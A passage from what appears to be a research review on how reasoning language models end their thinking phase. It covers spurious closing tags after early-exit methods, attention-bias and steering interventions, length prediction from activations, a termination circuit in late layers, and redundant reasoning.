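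| Model | Second tag with DEER | Second tag with DynaSoR | Median length without a second tag | Median length with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% | 240 | 574 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% | 494 | 1,593 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% | 223 | 1,187 |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% | 278 | 2,451 |

The two 14-billion-parameter models differ greatly, so size alone can't explain the problem. In the averages, the 30 AIME problems count as much as the 1,319 GSM8K problems. If every problem counts equally, R1-Distill-14B wrote a second tag in 8.5% of its replies with DEER (178 of 2,087).

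No model, on any benchmark, wrote a second closing tag after writing the first one itself. Second tags appeared only after inserted tags, including those the software inserted because the reasoning had reached its token limit.

Models also continued reasoning after the inserted tag more often when DEER had cut more of the reasoning. For R1-Distill-14B on MATH-500, the rate was low when DEER had cut less than 20% of the reasoning and about 40% when it had cut more than 90%. This is a correlation, because DEER's stopping point differed for each problem. Inserting the tag at several points in the same trace would separate the effect of the cut from the effect of the problem.

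### What the model writes between the tags

The text between the inserted tag and the second one looks like reasoning. In the affected MATH-500 replies from R1-Distill-14B with DEER, it had a median of 836 tokens and three "Wait"s. The text after the second tag had a median of 405 tokens and no "Wait"s. On AIME, the text between the tags had a median length of 4,674 tokens and contained 22 "Wait"s.

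The text between the two tags also tended to be longer when more reasoning was missing. Across 168 affected replies, its length in tokens had a correlation of 0.67 with the number of reasoning tokens that DEER had saved. The length of the text after the second tag had a correlation of 0.71 with the length of the model's normal answer. The model seems to finish at least part of its interrupted reasoning and then answer as usual.

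The position of the final answer fits this account. The prompt asked for a boxed answer, and on MATH-500, R1-Distill-14B normally ended 78% of its reasoning traces with one, just before the closing tag. It also wrote one before 93% of the second tags. The inserted tags never had a boxed answer before them, because DEER deletes the trial answer. The missing answer may be one reason the model does not treat the inserted tag as the end of its reasoning.

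The rate of second tags misses failures in which a model keeps reasoning until it runs out of tokens without writing another tag. With DynaSoR, R1-Distill-1.5B wrote a second tag in only two of its replies that contained "Wait", but 31 others hit the token limit. Its low rate in the table therefore understates how often it kept reasoning after the inserted tag.

### Increasing attention to the inserted tag

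Koh and colleagues added an attention bias α to the inserted tag while the model wrote its answer. The table shows the results for R1-Distill-14B with DEER. The figures for α = 2 combine results that the paper reports separately for affected and unaffected replies.

| α | MATH-500: second tag | Answer length | Accuracy | Five-benchmark average: second tag | Answer length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
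| −4 | 22.8% | 917 | 87.0% | 13.3% | 1,658 | 71.2% |
| 0 | 19.8% | 835 | 87.4% | 16.3% | 1,252 | 73.3% |
| 2 | 14.2% | 639 | 89.8% | 9.3% | 1,281 | 74.2% |
| 4 | 4.6% | 455 | 87.6% | 3.8% | 667 | 75.1% |

On MATH-500, more attention to the tag consistently meant fewer second tags and shorter answers. The averages across benchmarks follow this pattern less closely, mainly because of AIME. At α = −4, the number of AIME replies with a second tag fell from eight to three, but the average answer grew from 3,277 to 4,452 tokens. Some of these replies may have run out of tokens before reaching a second tag. At α = 2, AIME answers also became longer, which cancelled out the reductions on the other benchmarks.

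The useful range of α is narrow. At α = 8, the model's output became unstable. Koh and colleagues also lowered α as far as −256, which reduces attention to the tag to almost zero and is effectively a knockout. At that setting, second tags became much more common and answers much longer, but accuracy did not drop much.

Blocking the closing tag did not make the answers much worse, which is some evidence against the claim that the tag is the main place where the model gathers information from its reasoning for the answer. The evidence is incomplete because the blank line after the tag remained visible and could hold a copy of that information. The model could also work out the answer again in its longer replies.

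The effect was specific to the inserted tag, so a general disturbance to attention can't explain the improvement. Applying the same bias to the opening think tag, or to the token ten places before the inserted tag, did not clearly reduce second tags or answer length. Applying it to the token just before the inserted tag, normally a newline, increased both. Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern. Koh and colleagues did not try the bias on the blank line after the tag, which received the most attention of any token in the No-Think prompt in the Mid-Think experiments.

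### Results across models

The next table compares each method's results with and without the bias (α = 4 for R1-Distill-14B, α = 2 for the other models), averaged over the five benchmarks.

| Model and method | Second tag | Answer length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, DEER | 2.2% → 0.1% | 1,059 → 557 | 42.5% → 48.0% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, DynaSoR | 2.5% → 0.0% | 1,127 → 386 | 43.2% → 49.1% |
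| Qwen3-14B, DEER | 1.3% → 0.2% | 917 → 832 | 82.9% → 82.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, DynaSoR | 2.8% → 1.5% | 1,786 → 1,297 | 73.3% → 74.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B, DEER | 16.3% → 3.8% | 1,252 → 667 | 73.3% → 75.1% |
| R1-Distill-14B, DynaSoR | 28.4% → 13.0% | 1,761 → 1,065 | 74.0% → 70.0% |
| QwQ-32B, DEER | 33.9% → 28.0% | 2,282 → 2,213 | 83.2% → 81.1% |
| QwQ-32B, DynaSoR | 22.8% → 14.8% | 2,055 → 1,615 | 84.2% → 80.3% |

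The bias helped R1-Distill-1.5B even though that model rarely wrote a second tag. On the 39 AMC problems where it had not written one, its average answer fell from 2,104 to 232 tokens and accuracy rose from 51.3% to 56.4%. The median answer was already short without the bias, so the bias probably stopped a few answers that would otherwise have run to the token limit.

The bias had little effect on QwQ-32B, the model with the most second tags under DEER. Even with a stronger bias of α = 4, 57% of its affected replies on MATH-500 with DEER still had a second tag, compared with 19% for R1-Distill-14B. When Koh and colleagues gave QwQ-32B an empty think block, it wrote another closing tag in 60.3% of its replies, while the other models did so in at most 3.4%. They conclude that QwQ-32B's second tags come more from a pattern it learned in training than from weak attention. Yang and colleagues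 had already seen QwQ-32B continue reasoning after its closing tag and write duplicate tags. In their tests, NoThinking shortened its replies by only about 6%.

The bias also has a practical drawback, because the fastest software for running language models does not support this change to the attention computation. In slower software that does, R1-Distill-14B took an average of 72 seconds per answer on MATH-500 without the bias and 35 seconds with it. In the faster software, the model took 23 seconds without the bias.

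### The accuracy lost in affected replies

The average gain for R1-Distill-14B with DEER hides a loss. Koh and colleagues split the problems by whether the model had written a second tag without the bias, then compared accuracy at α = 4:

| Benchmark | Affected replies | Their accuracy | Unaffected replies | Their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 99 | 91.9% → 79.8% | 401 | 86.3% → 89.5% |
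| GSM8K | 44 | 84.1% → 68.2% | 1,275 | 91.5% → 93.7% |
| GPQA | 18 | 77.8% → 72.2% | 180 | 50.6% → 52.2% |
| AMC | 9 | 100% → 100% | 31 | 80.6% → 83.9% |
| AIME | 8 | 50.0% → 50.0% | 22 | 50.0% → 54.5% |

On MATH-500, the model lost 12 correct answers among the affected replies and gained 13 among the others, so the bias made answers worse in many of the cases it was meant to fix.

Koh and colleagues attribute most of this loss to where DEER stops the reasoning. If DEER stops it too soon, the model can make up for some of the missing steps by reasoning after the tag. The bias suppresses this extra reasoning, so the model answers from an unfinished trace. In one example, the model had to minimize a sum of square roots. Without the bias, it wrote 4,379 tokens after the inserted tag and found the correct value, 70√2. With the bias, it answered after 677 tokens and gave the wrong value, 10√65.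 The explanation also fits the larger losses with DynaSoR, which removed more reasoning than DEER from both R1-Distill-14B and QwQ-32B.

The way the groups were formed probably exaggerates the contrast. A model has to end its extra reasoning to write a second tag, so the affected group contains mostly replies that reached an answer. The unaffected group includes replies that ran out of tokens without a second tag. Almost any change to the model's output would therefore tend to lower accuracy in the affected group and raise it in the unaffected group.

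Scoring adds more noise because the grader looked for a boxed answer. On one interest-rate problem, the model answered 10% both with and without the bias, but the grader accepted only the answer with the bias because only that one was boxed. In other cases, the bias did make the answer worse. On one multiple-choice problem, the model answered correctly without the bias, but with it repeated "Wait, let me continue" until it reached its limit of 8,192 tokens.

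### Plain-text alternatives

Ordinary changes to the text can also prevent a second tag. Koh and colleagues compared several with the bias, again using R1-Distill-14B with DEER:

| Intervention | Second tag | Answer length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 1,252 | 73.3% |
| Attention bias, α = 4 | 3.8% | 667 | 75.1% |
| Another closing tag after the blank line | 4.4% | 761 | 73.3% |
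| Another closing tag directly after the first | 6.4% | 993 | 72.1% |
| Transition phrase before the tag | 0.1% | 444 | 74.6% |
| Start of a boxed answer after the tag | 1.6% | 136 | 74.2% |
| Second tag forbidden | 0.0% | 2,189 | 69.4% |

Blocking the second closing tag, by setting the tag's probability to zero throughout the answering phase, made the average answer 75% longer. The second tag is therefore both a sign that the model is still reasoning and its usual way of stopping.

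The transition phrase was "Based on the reasoning up until now, I will now present my final answer." It almost eliminated second tags and gave shorter answers than the bias. The bias had a slightly higher average accuracy, but only because it solved one more problem on AIME and one more on AMC. The phrase was more accurate on MATH-500 (89.6% against 87.6%) and GPQA (55.6% against 54.0%), and the two tied on GSM8K. Starting a boxed answer shortened the replies even more, but it works only for tasks with a short final answer.

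If accuracy fell because the affected replies needed their extra reasoning, the successful phrase, which suppresses that reasoning even more thoroughly, should have done at least as much harm. Koh and colleagues do not report accuracy with the phrase separately for the affected replies, so it may have caused the same losses in those replies and larger gains elsewhere. Another possibility is that the phrase led to a better answer from the same unfinished reasoning.

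Qwen3's official method for capping reasoning likewise adds a sentence before the closing tag. *Entertain, then Cancel* used that sentence with caps as low as 64 tokens. Koh and colleagues' results suggest that the sentence may be a large part of what ends the reasoning.

### Why a second tag works so well

Koh and colleagues see the success of the extra closing tag as consistent with their attention hypothesis, since it gives later tokens another tag to attend to. This is probably only part of the explanation, because an exact copy of the tag is equivalent to a bias of only ln 2, or about 0.69. If a head gives the tag 2% of its attention, a copy would raise the total to 3.9%, while a bias of 4 would raise it to 53%.

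Yet the extra tag reduced the rate to 4.4%, close to the 3.8% achieved with a bias of 4. A bias of 2, nearly three times ln 2, reduced it only to 9.3%. The extra tag therefore probably does more than add attention. Its position also matters, since it worked less well directly after the first tag than after the blank line.

One likely difference is the first word of the answer. Koh and colleagues' implementation processes everything up to the end of the inserted text without the bias, and that pass determines the first word's probabilities, so the bias can only affect later words. In the published examples, answers with and without the bias generally begin with the same word, often "Wait". In the 284 example, the model still began with "Wait" at α = 4, although it then finished in 369 tokens and wrote no second tag. An extra tag or a transition phrase can change the first word, and the experiments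 on "Okay" and "First" showed how much a first word can affect what follows.

To test whether the first word explains the result, researchers could force the same neutral first word in every condition and then compare the extra tag with biases of 0.69, 2 and 4. If the extra tag still matched a bias of 4, the first word would not be the explanation. They could also keep the extra tag in the text but block attention to it.

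### Training models to accept an inserted tag

NVIDIA found the same problem a year earlier and addressed it through training. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model with a user-set limit on reasoning tokens. After the model reaches the limit, the software inserts the closing tag at the next newline, or after 500 more tokens if no newline appears first. An early version of the model often wrote a second closing tag when the limit was low. It also wrote longer answers to compensate for the shortened reasoning.

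NVIDIA then added training examples in which the reasoning stopped after 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and the correct final answer still followed. After this training, the model consistently wrote replies with a single closing tag, and its answers no longer got longer when the limit was low. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that the next generation was also trained for this kind of control.

Spurious termination therefore depends at least partly on whether a model has seen interrupted reasoning in training. That may also help explain the difference between the two 14-billion-parameter models, since Qwen3 learned from examples with an empty think block as well as from full reasoning. NVIDIA did not measure attention to the tag before and after the extra training. The training may have worked largely without changing attention, because only a few of the model's layers use it. Far more use Mamba,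 which carries information forward in a running summary instead of attending to earlier tokens.

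## The thinking state at the end of the prompt

A model processes the whole chat template before it writes its first token, so the template may set the mode by leaving information in the residual stream at the end of the prompt, as well as by attracting attention later. *Local Residual Controllers for Thinking-Mode Entry in Open Language Models* looks for such a state and tests whether adding it to a prompt switches the mode. The paper is an anonymous NeurIPS 2026 submission and does not seem to have been published.

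### Adding the average difference

The researchers studied Qwen3.5-4B, Google's Gemma 4 E2B and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 4B. They ran each of 60 mathematics problems in both modes and recorded the residual stream at the last two positions of the prompt, at one chosen layer. They then averaged the difference between the modes:

**c** = (1/60) Σ<sub>i</sub> (**h**<sub>i</sub><sup>Think</sup> − **h**<sub>i</sub><sup>No-Think</sup>).

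To switch a new No-Think prompt, they added this vector at the same two positions:

**h**′ = **h** + α**c**,

where α sets the strength. For example, if one entry of the residual stream averages 3 in Think mode and 1 in No-Think mode, the matching entry of **c** is 2. With α = 1, a new prompt with a value of 1.4 moves to 3.4. The researchers chose α using only the 60 training problems.

They tested the vectors on 60 new problems from AIME 2025 and 2026. The test compared only the models' predictions for the first token of the reply, so the models wrote no answers. A prompt counted as switched if its Jensen–Shannon divergence from Think mode was below 0.6 and more than 0.1 lower than its divergence from No-Think mode. The 0.6 threshold is lenient, because the divergence can't exceed 0.69, but the averages were far below 0.6.

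| Model | Prompts switched | Average divergence from Think mode | Switched by the reversed vector | Switched by random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 60 of 60 | 0.1103 | 0 of 60 | 19 of 180 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 60 of 60 | 0.0002 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 180 |
| Nemotron Nano 4B | 60 of 60 | 0.0000 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 180 |

In total, the vectors switched all 180 prompts, while random vectors of the same size switched 19 of 540. On 30 broader prompts that went beyond mathematics, including coding, factual questions and other languages, the vectors switched all 30 in both Gemma and Nemotron but only 13 in Qwen3.5.

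A vector that only made the model write an opening think tag would also pass the test of predicting the right first token. In Nemotron, the vector raised the logit of the fragment that begins this tag by 17.9. There is some evidence of a broader change in Qwen3.5, where the vectors still worked on 10 of 10 prompts, in both directions, when the comparison excluded the usual opening words.

### How the state reaches the last positions

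The vector has to go at the end of the prompt. On another 42 prompts, adding Nemotron's vector at the last two positions switched all 42, while adding it 8 or 16 positions earlier switched none. The researchers report this control only for Nemotron.

They also used activation patching, copying the exact activations at the last two positions from a Think run into a No-Think run. This switched Qwen3.5 and Nemotron to Think mode on every prompt, while copying the activations at two other positions in the prompt never did.

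The Nemotron result is the more informative of the two because Nemotron's switch is an instruction in the system prompt, before the question, so both prompts should end with the same tokens. Copying the last two positions worked on every prompt only from layer 12 up. By that layer, information about the mode had evidently moved from the instruction to the end of the prompt.

In Qwen3.5, the last two tokens of the prompt differ between the modes. A Think prompt ends with an opening think tag and a newline, and a No-Think prompt ends with a closing think tag and a blank line. Copying these positions in the lowest layers is almost the same as editing the text, so the success of the patch from layer 3 is only weak evidence of a hidden state. A classifier identified Qwen3.5's mode from the residual stream in all 140 test cases, even when the user's message asked for the opposite mode, but it may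 have relied on the same difference in tokens.

To find out which part of the network carries the state, the researchers copied only the attention contributions or only the MLP contributions. Copying the attention contributions switched every prompt in both models. Copying the MLP contributions switched no prompts towards Think mode, and at most 17% of Qwen3.5's prompts in the other direction. Attention had to play some role in Nemotron, because an MLP can't bring information from the system prompt to a later position, but the experiment also shows that the attention contributions are sufficient to change the first prediction. Removing heads one at a time did not reveal a single head that controls the mode, so several heads probably write the state together.

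The state depends little on the question. Patching Qwen3.5 with the difference between modes from a different question still worked in 96 to 99% of cases. But the last two positions are not sufficient in every model. Liquid's LFM2.5 1.2B comes in separate thinking and instruct versions, and copying these positions from the thinking version did not switch the instruct version to thinking at any layer tested.

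### Separating the tokens of the empty block

The study also tested parts of the No-Think template on Qwen3.5. A closing think tag that was not part of the complete empty block gave predictions close to those of No-Think mode, with an average divergence of 0.05. Imitation closing tags and closing tags in other places did not reproduce No-Think mode.

When "Okay" replaced the usual ending, the divergence from Think mode was 0.65, but this compares predictions at different points in the text. After "Okay", a model is likely to write a comma, whatever its mode. After the normal Think ending, Qwen3.5 starts its reasoning, typically with "Thinking" or "Here". The large divergence therefore shows that "Okay" is not equivalent to the Think ending, but not that it fails to lengthen the reply, so it does not necessarily contradict the effect of "Okay" on Qwen3-8B in the Mid-Think experiments. "Okay"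 may well be a weaker trigger in Qwen3.5, which no longer tends to open with that word.

A generation test on 24 problems gives more direct evidence about length. The researchers ended the prompt at different points in the template and let Qwen3.5 write:

| End of the prompt | Average reply length | Replies cut off by the token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Think ending | 3,586 | 75% |
| Only the part shared by both modes | 2,022 | 37.5% |
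| Empty block, stopped before the closing tag | 984 | 12.5% |
| Empty block without the final blank line | 1,028 | 12.5% |
| Complete empty block | 1,072 | 12.5% |

The last three rows are nearly the same because the model adds what the template leaves out. In a related test on 60 prompts, the model always predicted the closing tag when the prompt stopped just before it, and always predicted the blank line when the prompt stopped just after the tag. In Qwen3.5, the blank line after the opening tag therefore seems to be enough to select No-Think mode. The test can't show whether the final blank line matters by itself, since the model writes it anyway.

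### Adding the vector while the model writes

Changing the template shortened Qwen3.5's replies by at least 70%, but adding a vector probably had little effect on length. In another test, the researchers added a vector during up to the first 64 tokens of the reply and then let the model continue freely. They evaluated it on 40 problems:

| Condition | Average length | Replies in a direct style |
|---|---|---|
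| No-Think | 530 | 92.5% |
| Think | 1,013 | 12.5% |
| Vector labelled "no-think → think" | 516 | 0% |
| Vector labelled "think → no-think" | 1,013 | 100% |

The arrows in the table's labels are ambiguous. They may run from the starting mode to the intended one, in which case the vectors completely changed the style of the replies but barely changed their length. However, the manuscript usually names the source of the copied activity first, and if the labels follow that order, the vectors changed the length and not the style. The first reading is more plausible, since the researchers designed these vectors to change how a reply begins. Under either reading, the table understates the normal difference in length, because 95% of the Think replies hit the token limit.

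### Predicting length before the reasoning starts

The controllers study treats the mode as a choice between two states. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, asked whether the end of the prompt also contains information about how long the reasoning will be. They used DeepSeek distillations from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and QwQ-32B. They recorded the residual stream at the opening think tag on problems from the MATH dataset, before the model had written any reasoning. They fitted a linear model to predict the number of reasoning tokens, training it on 90% of the problems and testing it on the rest.

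The correlation between predicted and actual length exceeded 0.8 in these models. In one example it was 0.84, so the predictions accounted for about 71% of the variance in length. Predictions improved in later layers.

Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models plan their reasoning length in advance. A simpler explanation for the correlation is that the residual stream encodes the question's difficulty. Hard problems lead to longer reasoning, so an estimate of difficulty read from it would predict length even if the model had no plan and stopped when it reached an answer.

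Length is also predictable in models without a separate reasoning phase. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) predicted the length of replies from three ordinary instruction-tuned models using the last position of the prompt. On natural-language tasks, the prediction error was 57 to 88% of the error from always guessing the median length.

For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, their controls show that the wording of the question could account for half of the improvement over guessing the median length. Guessing the median was wrong by an average of 58.7 tokens, compared with 50.5 when predicting from prompt length and word frequencies alone and 42.3 when predicting from the residual stream. The prediction can't be perfect, because sampling the same prompt repeatedly gave replies whose lengths differed from their median by about 35 tokens on average.

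Merzouk and colleagues also predicted length from later positions. In 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, these predictions were better than subtracting one from the first estimate for each token written. Later positions therefore usually contain newer information about length than the end of the prompt does.

### Changing length along one direction

To test whether the model uses such information, Sheng and colleagues looked for a direction in the residual stream that separates hard questions from easy ones. MATH has five difficulty levels. They subtracted the average activity for level 1 from the average for each higher level, which gave four vectors. These pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities around 0.99, and they were longer for harder levels. The researchers averaged them into one vector **r** per layer and added a multiple of it during generation:

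**h**′ = **h** + λ**r**.

A positive λ generally lengthened the reasoning and a negative one shortened it, while the length of the final answer hardly changed. The table shows reasoning tokens on GPQA, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | λ = −0.2 | λ = −0.1 | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B distillation | 1,022 (5.7%) | 5,251 (22.3%) | 6,998 (33.9%) | 7,876 (40.2%) | 8,380 (40.3%) |
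| 14B distillation | 886 (15.4%) | 3,910 (23.2%) | 6,366 (50.8%) | 5,927 (51.6%) | 5,137 (50.2%) |
| 32B distillation | 266 (17.4%) | 1,613 (19.1%) | 5,881 (55.8%) | 6,810 (59.8%) | 7,274 (54.3%) |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 (48.4%) | 7,368 (59.4%) | 8,088 (60.6%) | 8,763 (60.2%) | 9,863 (55.9%) |

The same λ had very different effects across models. At λ = −0.2, reasoning became 95% shorter in the 32-billion-parameter distillation but only 20% shorter in QwQ-32B. In the 14-billion-parameter distillation, reasoning became shorter whether λ was positive or negative.

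Much of the lower range is unusable on this benchmark. At λ = −0.1 and −0.2, all three distillations scored below the 25% expected from random guessing on GPQA's four-option questions. Many of their replies probably contained no valid answer. Even λ = −0.05, which shortened the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning by 20%, lowered its accuracy by 11 points.

Reasoning can be shortened more on easier tasks without losing much accuracy. On a task that asks what a piece of code returns, setting λ = −0.2 reduced the number of tokens QwQ-32B used from 1,682 to 1,054 and its score from 99.1% to 93.7%. A suitable positive λ raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks by 0.5 to 2.4 points, depending on the model.

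Negative steering also raised the logit of the closing think tag, but changing that logit directly did not give the same control. When Sheng and colleagues doubled it in the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, reasoning on MATH-500 fell from 3,393 to 1,013 tokens, but the answer grew from 386 to 5,795 tokens and accuracy fell from 92.2% to 56.2%. The model had apparently moved its reasoning into the answering phase, as some models do after an inserted closing tag. Sheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the tag's logit results from the plan rather than causing it, but the evidence is weak because multiplying a logit by a constant is a crude intervention.

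The researchers added **r** in every layer and at every position, so the steering experiment shows that a sustained change along this direction affects reasoning length. It doesn't test whether the model fixes that length in advance, which would require changing the activity only at the end of the prompt. Merzouk and colleagues also steered at every position. They multiplied the typical length of Llama-3.1-8B's replies by 0.65 to 1.21, but they caution that this doesn't show that the model normally uses this information.

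### How later tokens use the stored state

The controllers study locates the mode in a state at the end of the prompt, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that a small group of heads in Qwen3 keeps attending to the empty think block during the reply. Both can be true. The vector at the last prompt position determines the first prediction, but a transformer doesn't pass the residual stream from one position to the next. Later tokens can instead attend to the keys and values cached from that position and earlier ones.

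After the reply's first token, the stored state can influence the rest only through attention or through the words it has already led the model to write. In Qwen3's No-Think mode, the last two prompt positions belong to the empty thinking block, so heads that attend to them read the stored state.

The studies also differ in that the controllers study tested the first token of the reply, while Zhu and colleagues tested the later ones. Their knockouts show that attention affects those later predictions. The words already written affect them too, since "Okay" made Qwen3-8B reason for longer even after an intact empty block.

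A single change to the cache can also have a lasting effect, because every later token can attend to the changed entries. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) proposes editing the stored keys and values once instead of steering continuously throughout generation.

Adding a vector to the residual stream at one layer changes less of the cache. The researchers added Qwen3.5's Think vector at layer 15, which left the keys and values in earlier layers unchanged, so heads in those layers would still read the No-Think state. This could be one reason a vector can change the opening of a reply without making it much longer.

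Steering at every generated token avoids this problem. In Liu and Honavar's experiments, it closed roughly 70% of the accuracy gap between the modes at the best steering strength, but this does not show that changing the end of the prompt once would be enough.

An experiment could measure the contribution of continued attention by changing the stored state of a No-Think prompt once, in all layers, and forcing every reply to begin with the same few words. It could then compare reply lengths with and without attention to the changed positions. If replies became longer only when the model could attend to those positions, the stored state would be acting through continued attention. If the change didn't affect length once the opening words were the same, the state would matter mainly because it selects those words.

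## What makes a model go on reasoning or stop

The reasoning ends when the model writes the closing think tag. No token can attend to the tag before the model writes it, so whatever leads the model to write it must come from the prompt and the reasoning so far. The state at the end of the prompt carries some information about how long the reasoning will be, but the model's output at each step still determines whether the reasoning continues.

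### The termination circuit

In a July 2026 blog post, one researcher traced what makes Qwen3-1.7B go on reasoning or stop. The first step was to find when the model had done enough reasoning to answer. The researcher cut correct GSM8K traces at various points, added a phrase such as "The final answer is" and recorded the earliest point from which the answer was right and stayed right. The median was about 30% of the way through the trace. Accuracy collapsed when the researcher substituted reasoning from a different problem, so the model was using its own reasoning and not just guessing from the question.

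The researcher then split the closing tag's logit (its score as the next token) into the contributions of individual components. One MLP, in layer 27 of 28, supplied about 40% of it. Eight components, most of them MLPs, supplied 71%, and attention heads supplied very little. The tag's logit stayed far below the leading token's long after the answer was settled, then rose above it in one step when the model wrote its final answer sentence. The tag's rank made a similar late jump in the SyncThink trace.

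To find out what triggers the jump, the researcher inserted sentences into the middle of the reasoning and checked whether the closing tag became the most likely next token:

| Inserted sentence | Closing tag most likely |
|---|---|
| The model's own correct answer, after the answer was settled | 94% |
| The same sentence with a different number | 8% |
| The model's own correct answer, before the answer was settled | 16% |
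| The answer to a different problem | 19% |
| A random sentence that states no answer | 0% |

Stating an answer is therefore not enough to end the reasoning, because the number also has to be right for that point. The researcher concludes that late MLPs act as a gate that opens when the stated answer matches one the model has computed internally, and calls them the termination circuit. But the gate might instead open when the stated answer matches the visible text. Once the answer is settled, the reasoning often already contains the right number, and a different one would contradict it. Repeating the test on traces where the right number had not yet appeared would distinguish the two explanations.

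Attention must be involved, because MLPs cannot move information between positions. Some attention heads must bring the earlier result to the end of the inserted sentence, where the MLPs turn the comparison into a score for the tag. These heads contribute little to the score directly, but they affect it indirectly by supplying information the MLPs use.

Two interventions provide evidence for the role of the late MLPs. Switching off the top four at sentence boundaries left the model unable to stop, although its text remained coherent. Copying the internal state from the real stopping point to an earlier boundary made the model stop there in about 99% of cases. The second result is less striking if the copy comes from a late layer, because copying the last layer's residual stream would reproduce the prediction exactly.

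No single steering direction worked nearly as well as copying the full state. The best one recovered about 20% of that effect, though steering could change the model's choice when it had just stated an answer. This result is compatible with the experiments in which Sheng and colleagues, and Liu and Honavar, changed reasoning length by adding one vector. They added it at every token, which changes how the model reasons and so when it reaches an answer, whereas steering here had to trigger the tag at a single boundary.

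The researcher found a similar gate in Qwen3-8B and in Mistral's Magistral-Small-24B on MATH-500. The same person ran these replications, so the exact percentages are provisional. Koh and colleagues found boxed answers just before most of the closing tags that one model generated itself, which offers some independent support.

If the account is right, the easiest way to shorten reasoning is to get the model to state its answer sooner. It also suggests a limit on stopping rules based on the tag's score. *ThinkBrake* (2025) inserts the closing tag at the end of a sentence when

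log *p*(top token) − log *p*(closing tag) ≤ τ,

where the top token is the likeliest alternative to the tag. If this gap stays wide until the model states its answer, a small τ will rarely end the reasoning much earlier. A large τ will end it earlier, but on weak evidence that the model is ready.

### Reasoning after the answer is settled

Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, examined five reasoning models and found that they wrote 41 to 52% of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, reported even more redundancy. They cut each correct trace after its first step, then after its second, and so on, and forced an answer each time. If *k*\* is the first cut that gives the correct answer and *N* the number of steps, the redundancy is

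ρ = 1 − *k*\*/*N*.

A 20-step trace that gives the right answer after four steps has a redundancy of 80%. Across four models, including the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, average redundancy on GSM8K and MATH-500 ranged from 61% to 93%.

The second measure probably overstates the waste. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the median trace needed only its first step, which suggests the models could have solved many of these problems with almost no reasoning. The measure also counts the first correct answer even if the next cut would give a wrong one. When Zhai and colleagues had another model, gpt-4o-mini, answer from the same partial traces, redundancy was only 31 to 60%.

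Both figures also depend on hindsight. During generation, neither the model nor the software around it can determine with certainty whether the current answer will be the final one, let alone whether it is correct. Min and colleagues built a stopping method, PUMA, that waits until a reasoning step largely repeats the one before it and then checks that trial answers are confident and consistent. It saved 26% of tokens on average with no loss of accuracy, compared with the 41 to 52% that looked redundant afterwards. Checking can also use more tokens than it saves. In their tests on GPQA with an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model, DEER wrote so many trial answers that it used four times as many tokens as full reasoning.

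Zhai and colleagues attribute the redundancy to rewards that depend only on the final answer. They prove that if another step might help and carries no penalty, no finite expected stopping time is optimal, so training gives the model no reason to stop. The argument would fail if extra steps could make answers worse, and real training runs have token limits. It explains why a model might learn to keep checking, but not why it stops where it does.

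*Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) argues that models can already stop at the right point, but ordinary sampling hides this ability. The paper's search method keeps several partial traces at once and extends those with the highest average log-probability per token. On 100 MATH-500 problems, keeping four traces raised the accuracy of Qwen-7B (again the DeepSeek distillation) from 84% to 92% and cut its reasoning from 3,126 to 2,213 tokens. When traces were scored only by their newest token, accuracy fell to 79%.

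In the high-probability traces, the closing tag tended to be the top-ranked candidate as soon as it appeared. This is consistent with the termination circuit if these traces reach a stated answer sooner. But a search that compares several traces might find better solutions even if the model had no internal signal for when to stop, so the accuracy gain is weak evidence for the broader claim that it has one.

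### The word "wait"

Reflection words such as "wait" help keep reasoning going. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 100 replies from Qwen-1.5B that contained no "wait" and inserted one. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold. That probability must have started very low in replies that never used the word, so another "wait" may still have been unlikely. In ordinary replies, though, the model used an average of 106 reflection words, and wrong replies contained twice as many as correct ones. Hard problems could explain both the errors and the extra words.

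In *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2026) traced the word "Wait" through the layers of Qwen-7B by converting each layer's activity into token probabilities. Activity in layers 8 to 15 differed between requests for detailed and concise reasoning. Words such as "but" and "so" became likely in layers 16 to 21, and the probability of "Wait" rose only in the last layers. Steering layers 8 to 15 changed the relative probabilities of "but" and "so", and then the probability of "Wait". The decision to continue therefore seems to begin forming well before the final layers.

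Models mostly pick up the word "wait" from training data, as they do "Okay". *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 runs in which developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs the word stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. After fine-tuning on reasoning traces, 13 of 14 such base models adopted it. Reinforcement learning can make a model use the word more often if it already does so. In one version of Olmo-3-7B, the rate rose from 5.1 to 12.7 per 1,000 tokens. Counts of reflection words are therefore a poor way to compare reasoning between models with different training data.

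If good reasoning doesn't need the word, banning it might save tokens at little cost. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, tried this with a method called NoWait. They gave a very low logit to 17 words and their variants, including "wait", "but", "check" and "maybe". These are some of the results:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Average length |
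|---|---|---|
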